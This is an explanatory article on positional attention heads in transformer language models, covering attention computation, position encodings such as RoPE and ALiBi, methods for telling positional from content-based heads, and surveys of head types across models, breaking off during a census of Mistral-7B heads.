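# Positional attention heads in transformers and the role of position zero

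## Attention heads, masks and the ways position enters a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in image models, small patches of a picture. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a weighted average of vectors from other tokens for every token. In a standard transformer, only attention heads carry information between tokens, because the feed-forward blocks that alternate with attention process each token separately.

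A content-based attention head might attend to an earlier copy of the current word, wherever that copy appears. A positional head instead attends according to where tokens are, regardless of which tokens they are. If it always attends a constant number of steps before or after the current token, it is called a fixed-offset head. The most common example is the previous-token head, which attends one step back. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found a few mainly positional heads even in language models with a single layer.

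Other heads, called position-zero heads, give most of their attention to the first position of the input, which programmers number zero. Language models reliably give that position a disproportionate share of attention, and its role is still in dispute, according to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Understanding the dispute requires knowing how a single head computes its output, which tokens it may read, and how a model gets information about token order.

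### What one head computes

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. At any depth, this vector is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and feed-forward blocks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

A head multiplies each token's stream by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The head matches a token's query against the keys of other tokens, and the value carries the information a token passes on when another token attends to it. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 dimensions, and each of the eight heads in a layer used 64-dimensional vectors.

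Write $q_i$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the query, key and value at position $i$, and $d_h$ for their length. In a language model that reads from left to right, the head's output at position $i$ takes three steps, given here in a form close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

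The first step scores every visible token $j$ by taking the dot product of its key with the current query and dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$. These scores are the logits. Dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, large logits would leave the softmax with gradients too small for learning. The softmax is the second step, and it turns the logits into positive weights. The third step averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream, where the model adds it to what is already there.

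The softmax divides each numerator by the sum of all the numerators, so the weights $a_{i,j}$ for one query always add up to one. A standard head therefore cannot reduce its total attention. Subtracting 100 from every logit leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If no token matches the query and all the logits are equal, each of the $n$ visible tokens receives a weight of $1/n$.

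### A four-token example

Take the input "The cat sat down", with "The" at position zero, and two heads. For the previous-token head, suppose that the token one step back gets a logit of 4 and every other visible token a logit of 0. For the position-zero head, the token at position zero gets the 4. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^0 = 1$, the query at "down" gives its favoured token $54.6/57.6$, or about 0.948, and each of the other three $1/57.6$, or about 0.017. The full patterns, with weights in the order The, cat, sat, down and a dash for tokens that the query cannot see, are these:

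| Query | Previous-token head | Position-zero head |
|---|---|---|
| The (0) | 1, –, –, – | 1, –, –, – |
| cat (1) | 0.982, 0.018, –, – | 0.982, 0.018, –, – |
| sat (2) | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018, – | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018, – |
| down (3) | 0.017, 0.017, 0.948, 0.017 | 0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 |

Some rows don't add up to exactly one because of rounding. The first two rows are the same for both heads. At position 1 the previous token is position zero, so the two patterns can be told apart only at later queries. Both heads are positional because, by construction, replacing "cat" with "dog" changes nothing in the table.

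Suppose the four tokens have two-dimensional values of $(0.1, 0)$ for "The", $(2, 1)$ for "cat", $(-1, 3)$ for "sat" and $(0, 2)$ for "down". Real heads each compute their own values, but here both heads share the same ones to make them easier to compare. At "down", the previous-token head's weighted average is about $(-0.91, 2.90)$, close to the value of "sat". The position-zero head's average is about $(0.11, 0.10)$. Its weights are just as concentrated, but its output is close to zero because the value of "The", the token it attends to most, is tiny.

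A logit lead of 4 gives the favoured token about 95 per cent of the attention weight when four tokens are visible, but only about 5 per cent when 1,000 are. With 1,000 tokens, reaching 95 per cent takes a lead of nearly 10. How trained weights produce leads that large depends on the position encoding as well as the head.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

The example separates where a head attends, which the queries and keys determine, from what it moves from there, which the values and output matrix determine. A picture of attention weights tends to blur the two. Elhage and colleagues make the split exact by multiplying the matrices in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into one that scores pairs of tokens (the QK circuit), and the value and output matrices combine into another that maps a token's contents to what the head writes (the OV circuit).

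They support this with a thought experiment in which a model runs once while every head's attention pattern is recorded, then runs again with those patterns frozen. If the model has attention layers but no feed-forward blocks, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in computing the attention patterns. This leaves aside normalisation, the rescaling of vectors between steps.

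Because of this split, a positional head can choose its source purely by position and still move rich information about the word it finds there. The previous-token head in the example picks "sat" without regard to its meaning, then copies the information held at "sat". The split also means that a large attention weight is weak evidence of a large effect, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it. They observe that heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when nothing matches, and that the value vectors at those tokens are small.

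### Which tokens a token can see

The sums in the formula run over $j \le i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask suits next-token prediction, since a model that could attend to the next token during training would only have to copy it. It also lets one pass over a text produce a prediction at every position. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the logit of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, forbidden tokens get no weight, and the weights of the permitted tokens still sum to one.

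Encoders have no causal mask. In their bidirectional attention, the sums run over all positions, so every token can attend to tokens on both its left and its right. BERT, a widely used text encoder, works this way, and so do most vision transformers, for which "earlier" and "later" mean little when applied to image patches.

Under a causal mask, the token at position zero can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, whatever the queries and keys are, as the top row of the table shows. Later layers add no information about other tokens, because their input at position zero is computed from the first token alone. In a bidirectional encoder, by contrast, position zero can draw on the whole input from the first layer onwards.

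Some language models restrict the mask further with sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Once the window has moved past position zero, later tokens can't attend to it directly. Peng and colleagues cite Mistral, a family of open language models, as an example, and contrast it with Meta's LLaMA models, in which every token can attend to the first.

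### How position enters

In the attention formula, only the mask depends on token order. Without the mask, shuffling the input doesn't change the vector each token ends up with, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give identical vectors for "bites". *Attention Is All You Need* therefore added position information explicitly, and later designers have found several other ways to do so.

The simplest method, absolute embeddings, gives each position its own vector and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. The vectors can be learned, as in GPT-3, or fixed in advance as sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical results. Either way, position becomes part of the residual stream, so queries, keys and values can all carry it, and a head can learn to recognise position zero by its vector. A model with 1,024 learned embeddings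 has nothing to add at the 1,025th position.

**Rotary position encoding (RoPE).** RoPE leaves the residual stream alone and acts inside every head. It splits the query and the key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the short derivation. If $R(\phi)$ is a rotation by angle $\phi$, and each step along the sequence adds an angle $\theta$, then the dot product of a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$ is

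$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) = q^{\top} R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k .$$

The two absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance $n-m$. With 10 degrees per step, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 5 by 50, a difference of 20 degrees. The difference is the same at positions 107 and 105. Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed. In the classic setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in a little over six tokens, while the slowest pair in a head of 128 dimensions takes about 54,000. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that rotation does not change a vector's length, so RoPE affects only how well a query and a key line up. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes RoPE as the predominant method, so it is the main case to consider for current language models.

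**Distance penalties.** Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts a penalty from each logit in proportion to distance:

$$s_{i,j} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j).$$

The slope $m$ is a constant that differs from head to head. With eight heads, the slopes are $1/2, 1/4, \dots, 1/256$. In the steepest head, a token ten steps back has 5 subtracted from its logit, which cuts its weight relative to the current token by a factor of about 150. In the shallowest head, the subtraction is only 0.04, which barely changes the weight. Position zero is always the farthest visible token, so ALiBi penalises it more than any other. A related older method, used in the T5 model, learns a separate bonus or penalty for each distance but groups long distances together.

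In RoPE, ALiBi and the T5 method, position affects where a head attends, but no explicit position information is added to the values, which are the vectors the head moves.

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) reports that language models trained without positional encodings perform nearly as well as those trained with them. The paper compares the models by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. With 1.3 billion parameters, the model without encodings reached 13.10, against 13.05 with learned embeddings and 12.51 with ALiBi. A bidirectional model, which fills in missing words, did far worse without encodings, with a perplexity of 147.18 against 4.06 with learned ones.

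*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that unmasked attention cannot distinguish different token orders, while causal attention can. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each one. For example, suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, and only the token at position zero has a value of 1, while all others have 0. The head's output is then 1/2 at position 1, 1/3 at position 2 and 1/100 at position 99. The model could use this output to estimate position, though neighboring positions become harder to tell apart later in the sequence.

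Haviv and colleagues did find some kind of approximate position count in models without position encodings. They trained small classifiers to predict a token's position from its vector. The classifiers did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle of the network they were about as accurate as with learned embeddings, with more error towards the end of the sequence. Shuffling the words before a given token raised the model's loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model relies on word order, but not that it counts in this particular way. The largest model in the study had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and it always did slightly worse than comparable models with encodings.

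### What stands at position zero

Different models put different things at position zero. Many language models begin every input with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which corresponds to no word in the text. According to Peng and colleagues, LLaMA and Mistral do this, while Qwen and Pythia, two other families of open models, do not. In Qwen and Pythia, position zero holds whatever token the input starts with. Press and colleagues describe the common practice of cutting long texts into fixed-length pieces and processing each piece separately, so the first token of a piece can come from the middle of a clause.

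BERT-style encoders and many vision transformers put a marker called [CLS], short for "classification", at position zero. Like BOS, it matches no word or image patch. Developers use its final vector to represent the whole input, for instance to decide whether a review is favourable. [CLS] can attend to every token after it, whereas a causal mask prevents BOS from attending to any later token.

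## How to test whether a head follows position or content

The simplest test is to run a model on ordinary text, record a head's attention weights, and average them by offset, the number of steps from the query back to the token it attends to. A previous-token head has an average weight close to 1 at offset one. For a position-zero head, the test uses the average weight on the first token instead, because the offset to that token grows by one with each query. Both averages should leave out the first few queries, where the two patterns overlap and there are few tokens to attend to.

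Averaging a head's attention at each offset can hide variation between queries. A head that averages 0.5 at offset one may give the previous token half of its attention everywhere, or it may give it full attention at every other token and none at the rest. In the second case, the head is probably responding to something in the text. Under a rule from 2019 research on translation models, a head is positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position for at least 90 per cent of queries. That head would fail, but the rule ignores the size of the largest weight. With 100 visible tokens, a head that gives the previous token 0.02 and each of the others about 0.01 passes as easily as one that gives it 0.95. Position-zero heads also fail, because the offset to their target changes with each query.

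The bigger problem is that position and content are correlated in ordinary text. In English, the previous word is often also the grammatically related word, because articles and adjectives come before nouns, and auxiliaries before verbs. A head that links nouns to their articles attends one step back in "the cat" and two steps back in "the black cat". In a text with few adjectives, its attention from nouns is hard to distinguish from that of a previous-token head.

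A string of random tokens has no grammar, so a head that still attends one step back in it can't be following grammar. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) used random tokens in a similar way to measure induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. They repeated a random sequence, so that only the repetition could guide the head, and measured the attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its first occurrence.

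Random inputs can also mislead. If the repeated sequence is 50 tokens long, an induction head's target is always 49 steps back, so averaging attention by offset would make this content-based head look like a fixed-offset head. Varying the sequence length distinguishes the two. Random strings are also unlike the text a model learns from. In both models that Adler and colleagues tested this way, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, attention departed further from its usual averages on random tokens than on natural text. Some behaviour appears only with real language. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes an induction-like head that matches rhymes, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

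### Permuting the keys

A more direct test keeps the same tokens, changes their order and watches the logits. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned this idea into a definition. Fix the query, and write $L(x_k, j)$ for the logit it gives to the token vector $x_k$ when that vector stands at position $j$. The head acts positionally on the input if, for every permutation $\pi$ of the tokens before the query,

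$$L(x_{\pi(j)},\, j) = L(x_j,\, j) \quad \text{for every earlier position } j.$$

Putting a different token at position $j$ leaves the logit there unchanged. The head acts symbolically, which is their term for content-based behaviour, if

$$L(x_j,\, \pi(j)) = L(x_j,\, j) \quad \text{for every earlier position } j.$$

Here each token keeps its logit wherever it moves.

This example again uses "The cat sat down", with the query at "down". Head A is a previous-token head, head B attends to "cat" wherever it is, and head C attends to "cat" only when it is directly before the query. The table shows each head's logits at positions 0, 1 and 2 for three orderings of the tokens before "down".

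| Order | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sat | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The sat cat | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |
| cat The sat | 0, 0, 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Head A's logits never change, head B's follow "cat", and head C's change but don't follow "cat". All three heads have identical logits in the second row, so that sentence alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

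The definition applies to one input and one query at a time. The same head can act positionally on one text and symbolically on another, so calling it a positional head without qualification requires evidence from many inputs.

### Why only even attention can satisfy both conditions

Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can satisfy both conditions only if it gives every earlier token the same logit. Suppose a head satisfies both, and "The" is at position 0 and "sat" at position 2. Replacing "The" with "sat" at position 0 changes only the token, so the logit stays the same because the head acts positionally. Moving "sat" from position 0 to position 2 changes only the position, so the logit stays the same because the head also acts symbolically. The two original logits are therefore equal. The same argument works for any other pair, so the head gives every earlier token equal weight.

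The theorem extends this to heads that come close to satisfying both conditions. Let the query be the last of $n$ tokens, and let $\lambda$ stand for the $n-1$ logits of the tokens before it. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\delta^{\text{pos}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta^{\text{sym}}\rVert^2}{(n-1)!\,(n-1)}.$$

The vector $\delta^{\text{pos}}$ lists how much each logit changes when another token takes that position, for every permutation. The vector $\delta^{\text{sym}}$ lists how much each token's logit changes when the token moves. Each has $(n-1)!\,(n-1)$ entries, so the right-hand side is the mean squared violation of the positional condition plus the mean squared violation of the symbolic one. As in the proof above, we write the variance as half the mean squared difference between two logits picked at random, then use $(x-y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$ to split that difference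 into a change of token and a change of position.

For head A, the logits 0, 0 and 4 have a variance of about 3.56. The positional violation is zero and the mean squared symbolic violation is about 7.11, so the bound holds comfortably.

The bound is weaker than it looks for long texts. If 1,000 tokens precede the query, and one has a logit of 10 while the rest have 0, the head gives that token about 96 per cent of its attention, but the variance of the logits is only about 0.1. A small variance guarantees nearly even attention only if it is small compared with one divided by the number of tokens. A position-zero head in a long text has this pattern of logits. It can look almost symbolic on average, because a permutation changes the logits of at most two tokens, the one that leaves position zero and the one that replaces it. With the logits above, the mean squared symbolic violation is only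 about 0.2.

A head can also fail both of the theorem's conditions, as head C does, so the theorem doesn't divide heads into two classes. Urrutia and colleagues give a task in which the input is a list of labelled numbers, a label occurs more than once, and the model must return the number attached to that label's last occurrence. The model has to match the label by content and pick out the last occurrence by position. They prove that a simple one-layer model with a single head can solve the task only if the head acts neither purely positionally nor purely symbolically.

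### Scores from swapped sentences

Trained heads rarely meet either condition exactly, and a long text has too many permutations to test them all, so Urrutia and colleagues score heads by swapping blocks of text. Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be a head's average attention weights in blocks $i$ and $j$. After the swap, the head has weights $d'_i$ and $d'_j$ at the same two locations. The positional score is the cosine similarity between $(d'_i, d'_j)$ and $(d_i, d_j)$, and the symbolic score is the cosine similarity between $(d'_i, d'_j)$ and the reversed pair $(d_j, d_i)$. The method averages over swaps, giving more weight to those between blocks that received very different amounts of attention, which partly addresses the problem with long texts.

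Suppose a head gives one block an attention weight of 0.3 and another 0.1, and the weights stay at the same positions after the swap. Its positional score is 1. Its symbolic score is the similarity between $(0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.3)$, which is 0.6, even though the head has not followed the content. Attention weights are never negative, so the scores can't go below zero, and they are close to zero only when one block gets nearly all the attention. A symbolic score of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without the positional score. If the head gives both blocks 0.2, both scores are 1, as we would expect from the theorem.

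The main test used the instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma-2, which has 26 layers of eight heads each. Each prompt contained 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. Urrutia and colleagues chose nine evenly spaced sentences, swapped them in pairs and asked about each in turn.

Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers leaned towards symbolic behaviour. Across the model, heads that scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the answer was in the first sentence, but positional behaviour gradually took over as the answer moved towards the end of the list. A single score per head doesn't show this change because it averages over the answer's position.

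They ran similar analyses on four other models. Across the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, they report a close link between how a head behaves and which RoPE frequencies it uses. These families were trained separately, so the link is unlikely to be specific to Gemma. However, all the scores come from one artificial task with very regular sentences.

The experiment cannot show whether a position-zero head follows the position or the token there, because that token never moves. The prompts start with formatting markers and an instruction, and only the sentences after them move. Cosine similarity also ignores overall size, so a head that gives 99 per cent of its attention to position zero would get its scores from how it divides the remaining 1 per cent.

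A second difficulty is that the definition, taken literally, makes every GPT-2 head symbolic, including its previous-token heads. GPT-2 uses absolute embeddings, so its attention logits depend only on the vectors in the residual stream, and a permutation that moves a whole vector moves its position information too. RoPE models can have a milder form of this problem in later layers, because the causal mask lets them build up position information in the residual stream, as Haviv and colleagues found in models with no position encoding. Testing such heads requires separating position from content inside the vectors.

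### Separating the two inside the vectors

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the separation is nearly exact. Each vector entering the layer is a token embedding plus a position embedding, so Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, writes each key as a content part plus a position part. The logit is then a sum of two terms. The softmax takes the exponential of that sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so for a given query the attention weight on position $i$ becomes

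$$a_i = \frac{\text{pos}_i \cdot \text{content}_i}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j \cdot \text{content}_j}.$$

The factors $\text{pos}_i$ add up to one and form the head's positional kernel, the pattern the head would produce if every token were identical. The content factors raise or lower the weight of particular tokens.

Suppose the kernel gives the three nearest positions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, from farthest to closest. If the middle token has a content factor of 5 and the others have 1, the products are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.7, and the final weights are about 0.06, 0.56 and 0.39. The kernel is largest for the closest token, but the head puts more than half its attention on the middle one. Whether such a head counts as positional depends on how much the content factors vary in real text.

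The separation of position from content isn't perfect because GPT-2 normalises each vector before the attention step, using a scale that depends on the token and position together. Gibson replaces that scale with an approximation and checks the result on 100 texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For the six heads in the main analysis, the approximate pattern typically puts about 5 per cent of the attention on different positions from the true pattern.

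The kernels in this layer have three shapes. Local kernels concentrate on the nearest tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread over a wider stretch, and uniform kernels give all positions about the same weight. All three depend only weakly on the current token and keep roughly the same shape across query positions. When a head's kernel is uniform, the content factors determine which tokens it attends to, so the head can still be strongly content-based.

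The six heads have slowly decaying kernels and depend only weakly on content. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that the kernels decay over about 50 tokens and that the heads' joint output is close to a bag of the last 50 tokens, a summary that keeps the words but not their order. Gibson used that summary to find neurons that respond to the kind of surrounding text, including one that distinguishes British from American English.

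**Means and variance.** From the second layer on, the vectors no longer split so neatly, since attention and feed-forward blocks have mixed their contents. Averages can still recover part of the split. Write the residual-stream vector at position $t$ in text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + p_t + m_c + r_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $p_t$ is the average vector at position $t$ over many texts minus $\mu$, $m_c$ is the average vector of text $c$ minus $\mu$, and $r_{c,t}$ is the remainder. Passing these parts through a head's query and key matrices turns the logit into a sum of terms, one of which depends only on positions. If that term alone reproduces the attention pattern, the head is positional. The method assumes that texts have the same mix of content at every position, which is doubtful near the start of a document, where titles and openings are common. It also treats position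 as a count from the start of the input, so position within a sentence ends up in the remainder.

An analysis of variance measures how much of a head's behaviour position and content each explain. It takes a table of the logits for every token at every position, with the query held fixed, and divides the variation into parts due to position, the token and the interaction between them. Position explains all the variation for head A, and the token explains all of it for head B. For head C, only one of the nine combinations of token and position has a logit of 4, so position explains a quarter of the variation, the token a quarter and the interaction half. A kernel multiplied by content factors cannot represent an interaction, so it would describe head C badly. Gibson's small error suggests that such interactions matter little in the first-layer heads he studied, but it is not evidence about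 heads in later layers.

### Comparing a head with its average

Adler and colleagues take a different route. They ask how well the tokens in a text predict a head's output when their order is ignored. From about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText they estimate $W_{st}$, the average attention that a query token of type $s$ gives to tokens of type $t$ when $t$ is present. They also estimate $\mu_t$, the average value vector of type $t$. In the simple case where no token repeats, their prediction for a context $X$ is

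$$\hat z = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\; \mu_t .$$

Shuffling the context does not change the mean-field prediction of a head's output. The mean-field deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between the head's actual output and this prediction, so it is zero when the two point in the same direction.

One test ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by averaging each head's output over every context with the same query token, then comparing that average with the averaged prediction. Five of the top seven heads carried information about position. For these five, 90 to 99 per cent of the variation in output for a given token type lay in the directions that GPT-2 uses to represent position. Three attend to the BOS token, one attends widely across the text, and one usually attends to the token just before the query.

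Four previous-token heads rank near the bottom by deviation, so a high deviation is not a reliable test for positional heads. In a single text, the prediction for such a head is poor because it spreads attention over many tokens, while the head attends to only one. Averaging over many texts removes this error, because the average output at "York" reflects the words that usually come before "York", and $W_{st}$ already contains that statistic. Heads that attend to copies of the current token also rank low, because the token types alone are enough to predict their attention. The lowest-ranked heads therefore include some of the model's most positional and some of its most content-based.

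Still, the ranking is also useful because it can separate heads by what they move, which attention patterns alone cannot reveal. One of the five high-ranking heads usually attends one step back, as the low-ranking previous-token heads do, so an average by offset would group them together. But the high-ranking head passes on the previous token's position, while the averages for the low-ranking heads fit what one would expect from ordinary word pairs.

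### One head, several behaviours

All these tests also rely on the assumption that a head does one thing. Luger and colleagues found an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, that does at least three. Earlier work had studied how it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, it also attends within years and within long words. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". In both cases, the head attends from the second part to the first.

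In years and in words split into two tokens, the head attends exactly one token back, so it would get a sizeable previous-token score on a text full of dates and technical terms. If the text had many line breaks instead, its attention distance would vary with line length. Both results would be correct, but each would describe only part of the head's behavior.

To check whether the head treats the three cases differently, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest effect and plotted them along the directions in which they vary most. All three plots showed separate clusters for years, split words and line breaks. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not proof, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. They also tried one year after another in the same sentence and found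 that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that examples had not revealed.

Tests that label each position by its visible token can also miss content that drives a head's attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head in the same model attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

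They don't establish how often heads follow a rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". A head could implement such a rule by giving A's keys higher logits than B's. If B is the token at position zero, a content-based head would look like a position-zero head on every text without A.

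## The patterns that recur and how common they are

The same few positional patterns appear in models with very different designs and training data. One head can do several things, so a label such as "previous-token head" describes only what the head mostly does on the texts tested. Researchers name heads by layer and number, usually counting both from zero, so L0H7 is head 7 in layer 0.

### The current token and its neighbours

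The simplest pattern is attention to the current token. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for heads that favour a fixed offset in three open models with RoPE: Google's Gemma-7B, Meta's Llama3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 500 long texts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, through each model and averaged every head's attention at offsets from zero to four. They left out the first four positions, which attract unusually large weights. Gemma's L0H4 and Qwen's L18H7 both gave the current token an average weight of 1.000. A head like this moves nothing between tokens and only applies a fixed linear map to the current token's vector.

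The sharpest previous-token head found is Gemma's L0H7, with an average attention weight of 0.904 at offset one. On prompts of random tokens, the average rose to 0.999, so grammar can't explain the pattern. Qwen's sharpest, L21H15, averages 0.699 and is in the last quarter of the model.

A next-token head is possible only without a causal mask, so the well-documented examples come from encoders, though diffusion language models can have them too. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens through BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, put more than half of their attention on the next token on average. Four heads, one each in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half on the previous token. Most of BERT's heads put little attention on the current token.

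*EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) examines one next-token head, numbered 2-0. The tool took the head's output at the word "of" in a sample sentence and searched the text of *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 places where the output was most similar. At all 50, the head pointed to the following word. Many of the matches were prepositions followed by a possessive such as "his" or "her", so the head's output also reflects the words involved. Because the search selected these places for their similarity to a single example, the result doesn't show how often the head attends to the next word in general.

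### Two steps back, local windows and slow decay

Heads that attend two steps back are less precise than previous-token heads. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a blog post, describes one in the first layer of a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. When the model receives position embeddings but no token embeddings, the head gives about 0.59 of its attention to the token two steps back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the one three steps back. With the same input, the previous-token head in that layer, L0H3, puts nearly all of its attention one step back. When random tokens are added, the look-back-two head's attention spreads into something like a weighted average of the last five tokens.

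The large models show the same loss of precision. The highest average attention that Cheng and colleagues found at offset two was 0.302, in Gemma's L0H1. That head also averaged 0.197 at offset three, 0.101 at offset four and at least 0.1 at offset one, so the previous four tokens receive at least 70 per cent of its attention. "Local-window head" therefore describes it better than "look-back-two head". Llama3's L0H0 also passes 0.1 at each of these four offsets.

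Cheng and colleagues skipped offsets from 5 to 499, where attention to related words nearby would be hard to separate from attention to a position. Further back, they found faint peaks in the first two layers of Llama3 and Qwen2.5, some of them thousands of tokens from the query. The cutoff was an average weight of 0.001, about five times an even share among 5,000 tokens, so these peaks can be much weaker than the peak in a head that attends mainly to a neighbouring token.

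GPT-2 small has both local windows and slower decay in its first layer. In one grouping of that layer's 12 heads, heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five tokens, which would help the model recognise familiar phrases and words that the tokenizer has split. Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have slowly decaying kernels. Heads 1 and 5 attend almost entirely to earlier copies of the current token, and the role of head 11 is unclear. The groups overlap slightly, since head 10 also favours earlier copies of the current token.

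### Uniform attention

Head 5 in that layer has a nearly uniform kernel, but its attention concentrates on duplicates. Clark and colleagues found heads with much broader attention in BERT's first layer. These heads typically put at most 10 per cent of their attention on any single word, and their output was roughly an average over the whole passage.

*ART* (2026), a paper on improving the factual accuracy of language models, sorts the heads in the first two layers into uniform, local and scattered types. It ranks the heads by how far their attention patterns are from perfectly even. The ranking runs from uniform to local with no natural gap, so the number of "uniform heads" in a model depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

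### The first token and the last

L4H1 in Pythia 1B, an open language model with 128 heads, is a good example of a head that attends to the first token. Xu (2026) identified it in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* with a test on 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens each. The test measures attention from a query at the end of the sequence to several kinds of target, including the first, previous and current tokens, and divides each result by a baseline for the other positions. A head gets the label of the target with the highest ratio, if that ratio is at least 30.

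By this test, 54 per cent of the heads in Pythia 1B are first-token heads, as are 78 per cent of those in OLMo 1B, another open model of about the same size. In a 124-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 type, the figure is 20 per cent. Xu's formula uses an even share of attention as the baseline, which would limit the ratio to about 255, but some reported ratios run into the millions, so the baseline must be what the other positions actually receive. With either baseline, a head at the threshold ratio of 30 gives the first token only 10 to 12 per cent of its attention. That is well short of a majority, so the share of true position-zero heads could be far smaller than these figures.

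"Last token" means something different in each architecture. In an encoder it is the end of the input, where BERT places a separator token, [SEP]. If the input is two texts, each ends with [SEP]. Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in 128 would get only 1/64. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to [SEP], possibly because the head's function doesn't apply to them.

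Attention in these heads seems to depend more on the [SEP] marker than on the end position. Over 90 per cent of the attention from [SEP] tokens goes to [SEP] tokens, and one of the two [SEP] tokens is in the middle of the input. A stricter test would move the marker without changing the input's length.

In a causal model, the last token a query can attend to is its own, so a "last-token head" is a current-token head, like Gemma's L0H4. Line breaks and other separators can still attract attention from later tokens.

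### A census of Mistral-7B

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) accounts for the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, including those that would fail the threshold used in a head count. The census covers 102,400 queries in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens, taken from four Project Gutenberg novels. For each head and query, Oskin sorted attention by its target. The categories include distances, such as the previous token or the band from 17 to 64 tokens back, and targets that depend on content, such as an earlier copy of the current token or a matching quotation mark.

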